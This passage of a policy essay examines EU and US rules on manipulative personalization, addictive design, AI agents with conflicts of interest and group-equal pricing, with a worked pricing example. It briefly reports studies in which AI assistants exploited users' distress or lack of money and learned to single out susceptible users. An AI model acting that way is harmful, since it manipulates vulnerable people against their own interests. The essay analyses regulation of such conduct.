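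Article 12 has a similar gap. It bans profiled advertising that uses specially protected data, such as information about health, beliefs or sexual orientation. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. Meineck notes that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. A regulator could challenge such an advertisement under the draft's general ban on unfair practices, but would have to prove unfairness case by case.

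### The AI Act's bans

The EU's 2024 AI Act doesn't require the operator to know who is vulnerable. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

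The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* covers distortion that is either the system's objective or its effect, so an operator can break the vulnerability ban without meaning to exploit anyone. This matters because, as Williams and colleagues showed, a model can learn to single out susceptible users from their ratings alone.

The bans don't depend on individual profiles either. In one of the Commission's examples, described by the law firm Wiggin, an algorithm targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. Everyone in the postcode might see the same offer.

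The harm requirement excludes far more. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and depends on factors such as its severity and scale, how vulnerable the victims are and whether it can be reversed. An assistant that tells a patient to stop taking antibiotics could plausibly meet this test. It is much less clear that an assistant would meet it by persuading a customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, even if the customer had just said money was tight.

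The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than the one in the Digital Fairness Act. Jiang and colleagues found that assistants exploited both distress and lack of money. Lack of money may count as a specific economic situation, but ordinary grief or anxiety isn't obviously on the list. The ban on manipulative techniques would have to cover an operator that exploited them.

The Commission's guidelines allow personalization that helps users. One example of lawful persuasion from Arthur Cox is recommendations based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the bans as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the bans don't protect autonomy for its own sake, because hidden influence that does no significant harm stays legal. An AI would be allowed to do what the martini drinker's friends did when they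 steered her toward a decision she preferred.

### Addictive features and feeds

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Most of these features work without personal data. The draft also counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so the rules can apply even when users pay nothing.

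Companies would mainly have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its public consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users have to opt in. These respondents chose to take part and already supported regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what most users want.

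Meineck and Domínguez de Olazábal both fear that the switches will become as annoying as cookie banners. An off switch helps people who know they have a problem and can find the setting. People who struggle to stop scrolling may be the least likely to use it, though some would probably welcome the help. Turning the features off by default would protect these people without anyone having to identify them, but people who enjoy autoplay would need an extra click.

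Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. This requirement applies whether or not users are harmed or vulnerable. The platform can keep the same goal, so someone who chooses this version may still get autoplay and a feed that ranks posts by their average engagement.

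American laws on "addictive feeds" largely depend on personalization, although they sound like rules about design. California and New York passed similar laws in 2024. California's law defines an addictive feed as one that chooses or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the viewer chose to follow. Companies need a parent's consent to show such a feed to a minor. A feed that shows every teenager the same popular but infuriating videos would fall outside the definition.

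Until the end of 2026, the restriction in California's law as passed applies only if the company actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, the company must reasonably determine that a user is *not* a minor before showing the feed without consent. This removes the incentive to avoid learning users' ages, but companies may have to check the ages of adults as well.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the law under the First Amendment. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed restrictions as a whole. It reasoned that whether a feed expresses a company's own views depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't settle the question for all its members, though individual companies could still bring their own cases. The court did block a rule requiring platforms to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

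### AI agents with a conflict of interest

The Digital Fairness Act would place extra duties on AI agents when a conflict of interest makes optimization *against* users possible. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) explains that Article 26 would let consumers choose, when they first use software that can make contracts for them, whether to approve every purchase, only those that meet certain criteria, or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for approval, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy.

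The duty to disclose requires neither personalization nor proof of harm. An agent would have to disclose the commission whether it steered every traveller toward the same sponsored airline or only wealthy ones. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues similarly that the conflict of interest is itself the breach, although Article 26 lets the provider keep the conflict if the consumer approves the purchase.

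The rule would give companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts, since an agent that has to keep asking for approval is less convenient. Investigators would also have evidence to check, because payments between companies leave records.

However, the traveller might not learn from the disclosure that a similar flight costs half as much. The article also excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover an agent that arranged the payday loans in Wu and colleagues' test. It may not cover an assistant that only gives advice and can't make purchases or other legally binding decisions.

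### Equal prices across groups

Another kind of law allows personalized prices but forbids sellers to treat protected groups differently. Such laws may already apply to personalized pricing. *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code* (Dino, 2026) reports a warning to that effect from Canada. Simply forbidding a seller to use race or gender may achieve little, because the seller's other data can reveal much the same information.

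*Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) analyses a stricter rule for a monopolist that knows what each buyer would pay. Among people who cost the same to serve, two groups, such as women and men, must face the same distribution of prices. A lender could still charge more for a riskier loan, but it couldn't charge women high rates more often than men with the same risk.

They show that the seller in effect pairs people across the groups, shows both members of a pair the same price, and chooses the pairs and prices that earn the most.

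Suppose a good costs nothing to make. The three people in group L would pay €1, €3 and €6, and the three in group H would pay €4, €5 and €10. Without a rule, the seller charges all six their maximum. With the rule, the seller can do no better than the following:

- It pairs L's €3 buyer with H's €4 buyer and charges both €3.
- It pairs L's €6 buyer with H's €5 buyer and charges both €5.
- It pairs L's €1 buyer with H's €10 buyer and charges both €10, so only the second one buys.

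Each group now sees prices of €3, €5 and €10. An even stricter rule would require the groups to buy equally often and *pay* the same prices.

| Rule | Revenue | Group L's surplus | Group H's surplus | People who don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | €29 | €0 | €0 | None |
| Same prices offered | €26 | €1 | €1 | L's €1 buyer |
| Same purchases and prices paid | €20 | €0 | €9 | None |
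| One price for everyone (€4) | €16 | €2 | €7 | L's €1 and €3 buyers |

Offering both groups the same prices helps one person in each, but it shuts out the buyer who can afford the least. The stricter rule shifts the benefit to group H. To sell to L's €1 buyer, the seller has to give someone in H the same low price. L's €6 buyer also pays the full €6, because he is paired with H's €10 buyer. Strack and Yang prove that this rule also helps the high-value group and hurts the low-value one in their general model.

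Whether that is unfair depends on who belongs to group H. Its members may be richer, or they may pay more because they have fewer alternatives, like the Staples customers with no rival shop nearby. Size also matters, because as a group's share of the market grows, the seller fits prices more closely to its members and their surplus falls.

Requiring equal prices between groups also doesn't ensure that individuals are charged fairly. A seller could comply while overcharging lonely or misinformed people in both groups at the same rate.

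A regulator can test compliance with such a rule statistically, without proving what any one customer lost. Strack and Yang cite the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened 32 fair-lending investigations in 2022. It looked into "statistically significant disparities" in how often Wells Fargo lowered interest rates for female and Black applicants.

### Proving harm and finding the people at risk

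A rule that depends on harm can allow useful personalization. Under Article 13, a seller could keep most of the personal discounts that a strict American ban would remove. A harm-based rule can also cover uniform schemes, although Article 13 applies only to personalized prices.

Article 13 has the difficulties of both approaches. An investigator would have to show profiling, much as under an American ban, as well as likely harm, a minor or vulnerable buyer, and the trader's knowledge. To establish harm, the investigator might have to work out whether a price was a surcharge or a discount, the same problem as with the €9 and €12 lamps.

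Customers will struggle to supply this evidence because, as Osborne Clarke notes, they often can't find out how an algorithm works or how a company processes their data. BEUC wants businesses to have to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. It also wants the law to cover unfair practices regardless of the harm they cause. Shifting the burden of proof seems easier to justify, since the company has the records and could compare its own prices or replies for different customers. Removing the harm test would make cases simpler, but regulators would need some other way to separate exploitation from ordinary salesmanship.

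Protecting vulnerable people can also put their privacy at risk if companies have to identify them first. A shop that must spare people in financial distress has a reason to collect evidence of distress, which it could later use for marketing or lose in a data breach. A seller that equalizes prices by pairing people across protected groups needs to know which group each person belongs to. The draft avoids this problem by not requiring traders to collect more data, but it therefore can't protect people whom the trader hasn't recognized as vulnerable.

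Regulators can partly avoid the dilemma by testing systems with paired messages from invented customers, as Jiang and colleagues did. These tests would show whether an assistant responds differently to different customers, and they wouldn't require collecting real people's secrets. They would work less well on a system that relies on years of purchase history, which is hard to fake, or on one that misbehaves with only 2% of users.

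Design rules avoid more of the problem, because a company that removes a fake deadline for everyone also protects vulnerable people without having to identify them. Some critics of vulnerability rules also favour this approach. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, opposes building protection around people's vulnerability and the sensitivity of their data, partly because parallel rules could undermine privacy. It wants lawmakers to define unfair and manipulative practices more precisely. Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants much stronger regulation, also values the clear limits that a blacklist sets.

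A fixed list can't keep up with a system that constantly tests new designs. The draft would let the Commission add newly discovered dark patterns without a new law, and Article 29 bans designs that undermine compliance. A policy brief published by the DSA Observatory goes further and calls for a ban on design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. That would cover both uniform and personalized schemes. But almost every business designs its shop to make money, and a company couldn't tell from the brief's wording alone which designs it had to change.

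Design rules also work least well in the cases that most support a personalization trigger. If an assistant pressures one frightened customer at the worst moment, using a true sentence on an honest-looking page, an inspector could approve every screen and still miss the pressure. To detect it, someone would have to compare what the assistant told that customer with what it told others, and examine the data and instructions behind the difference.
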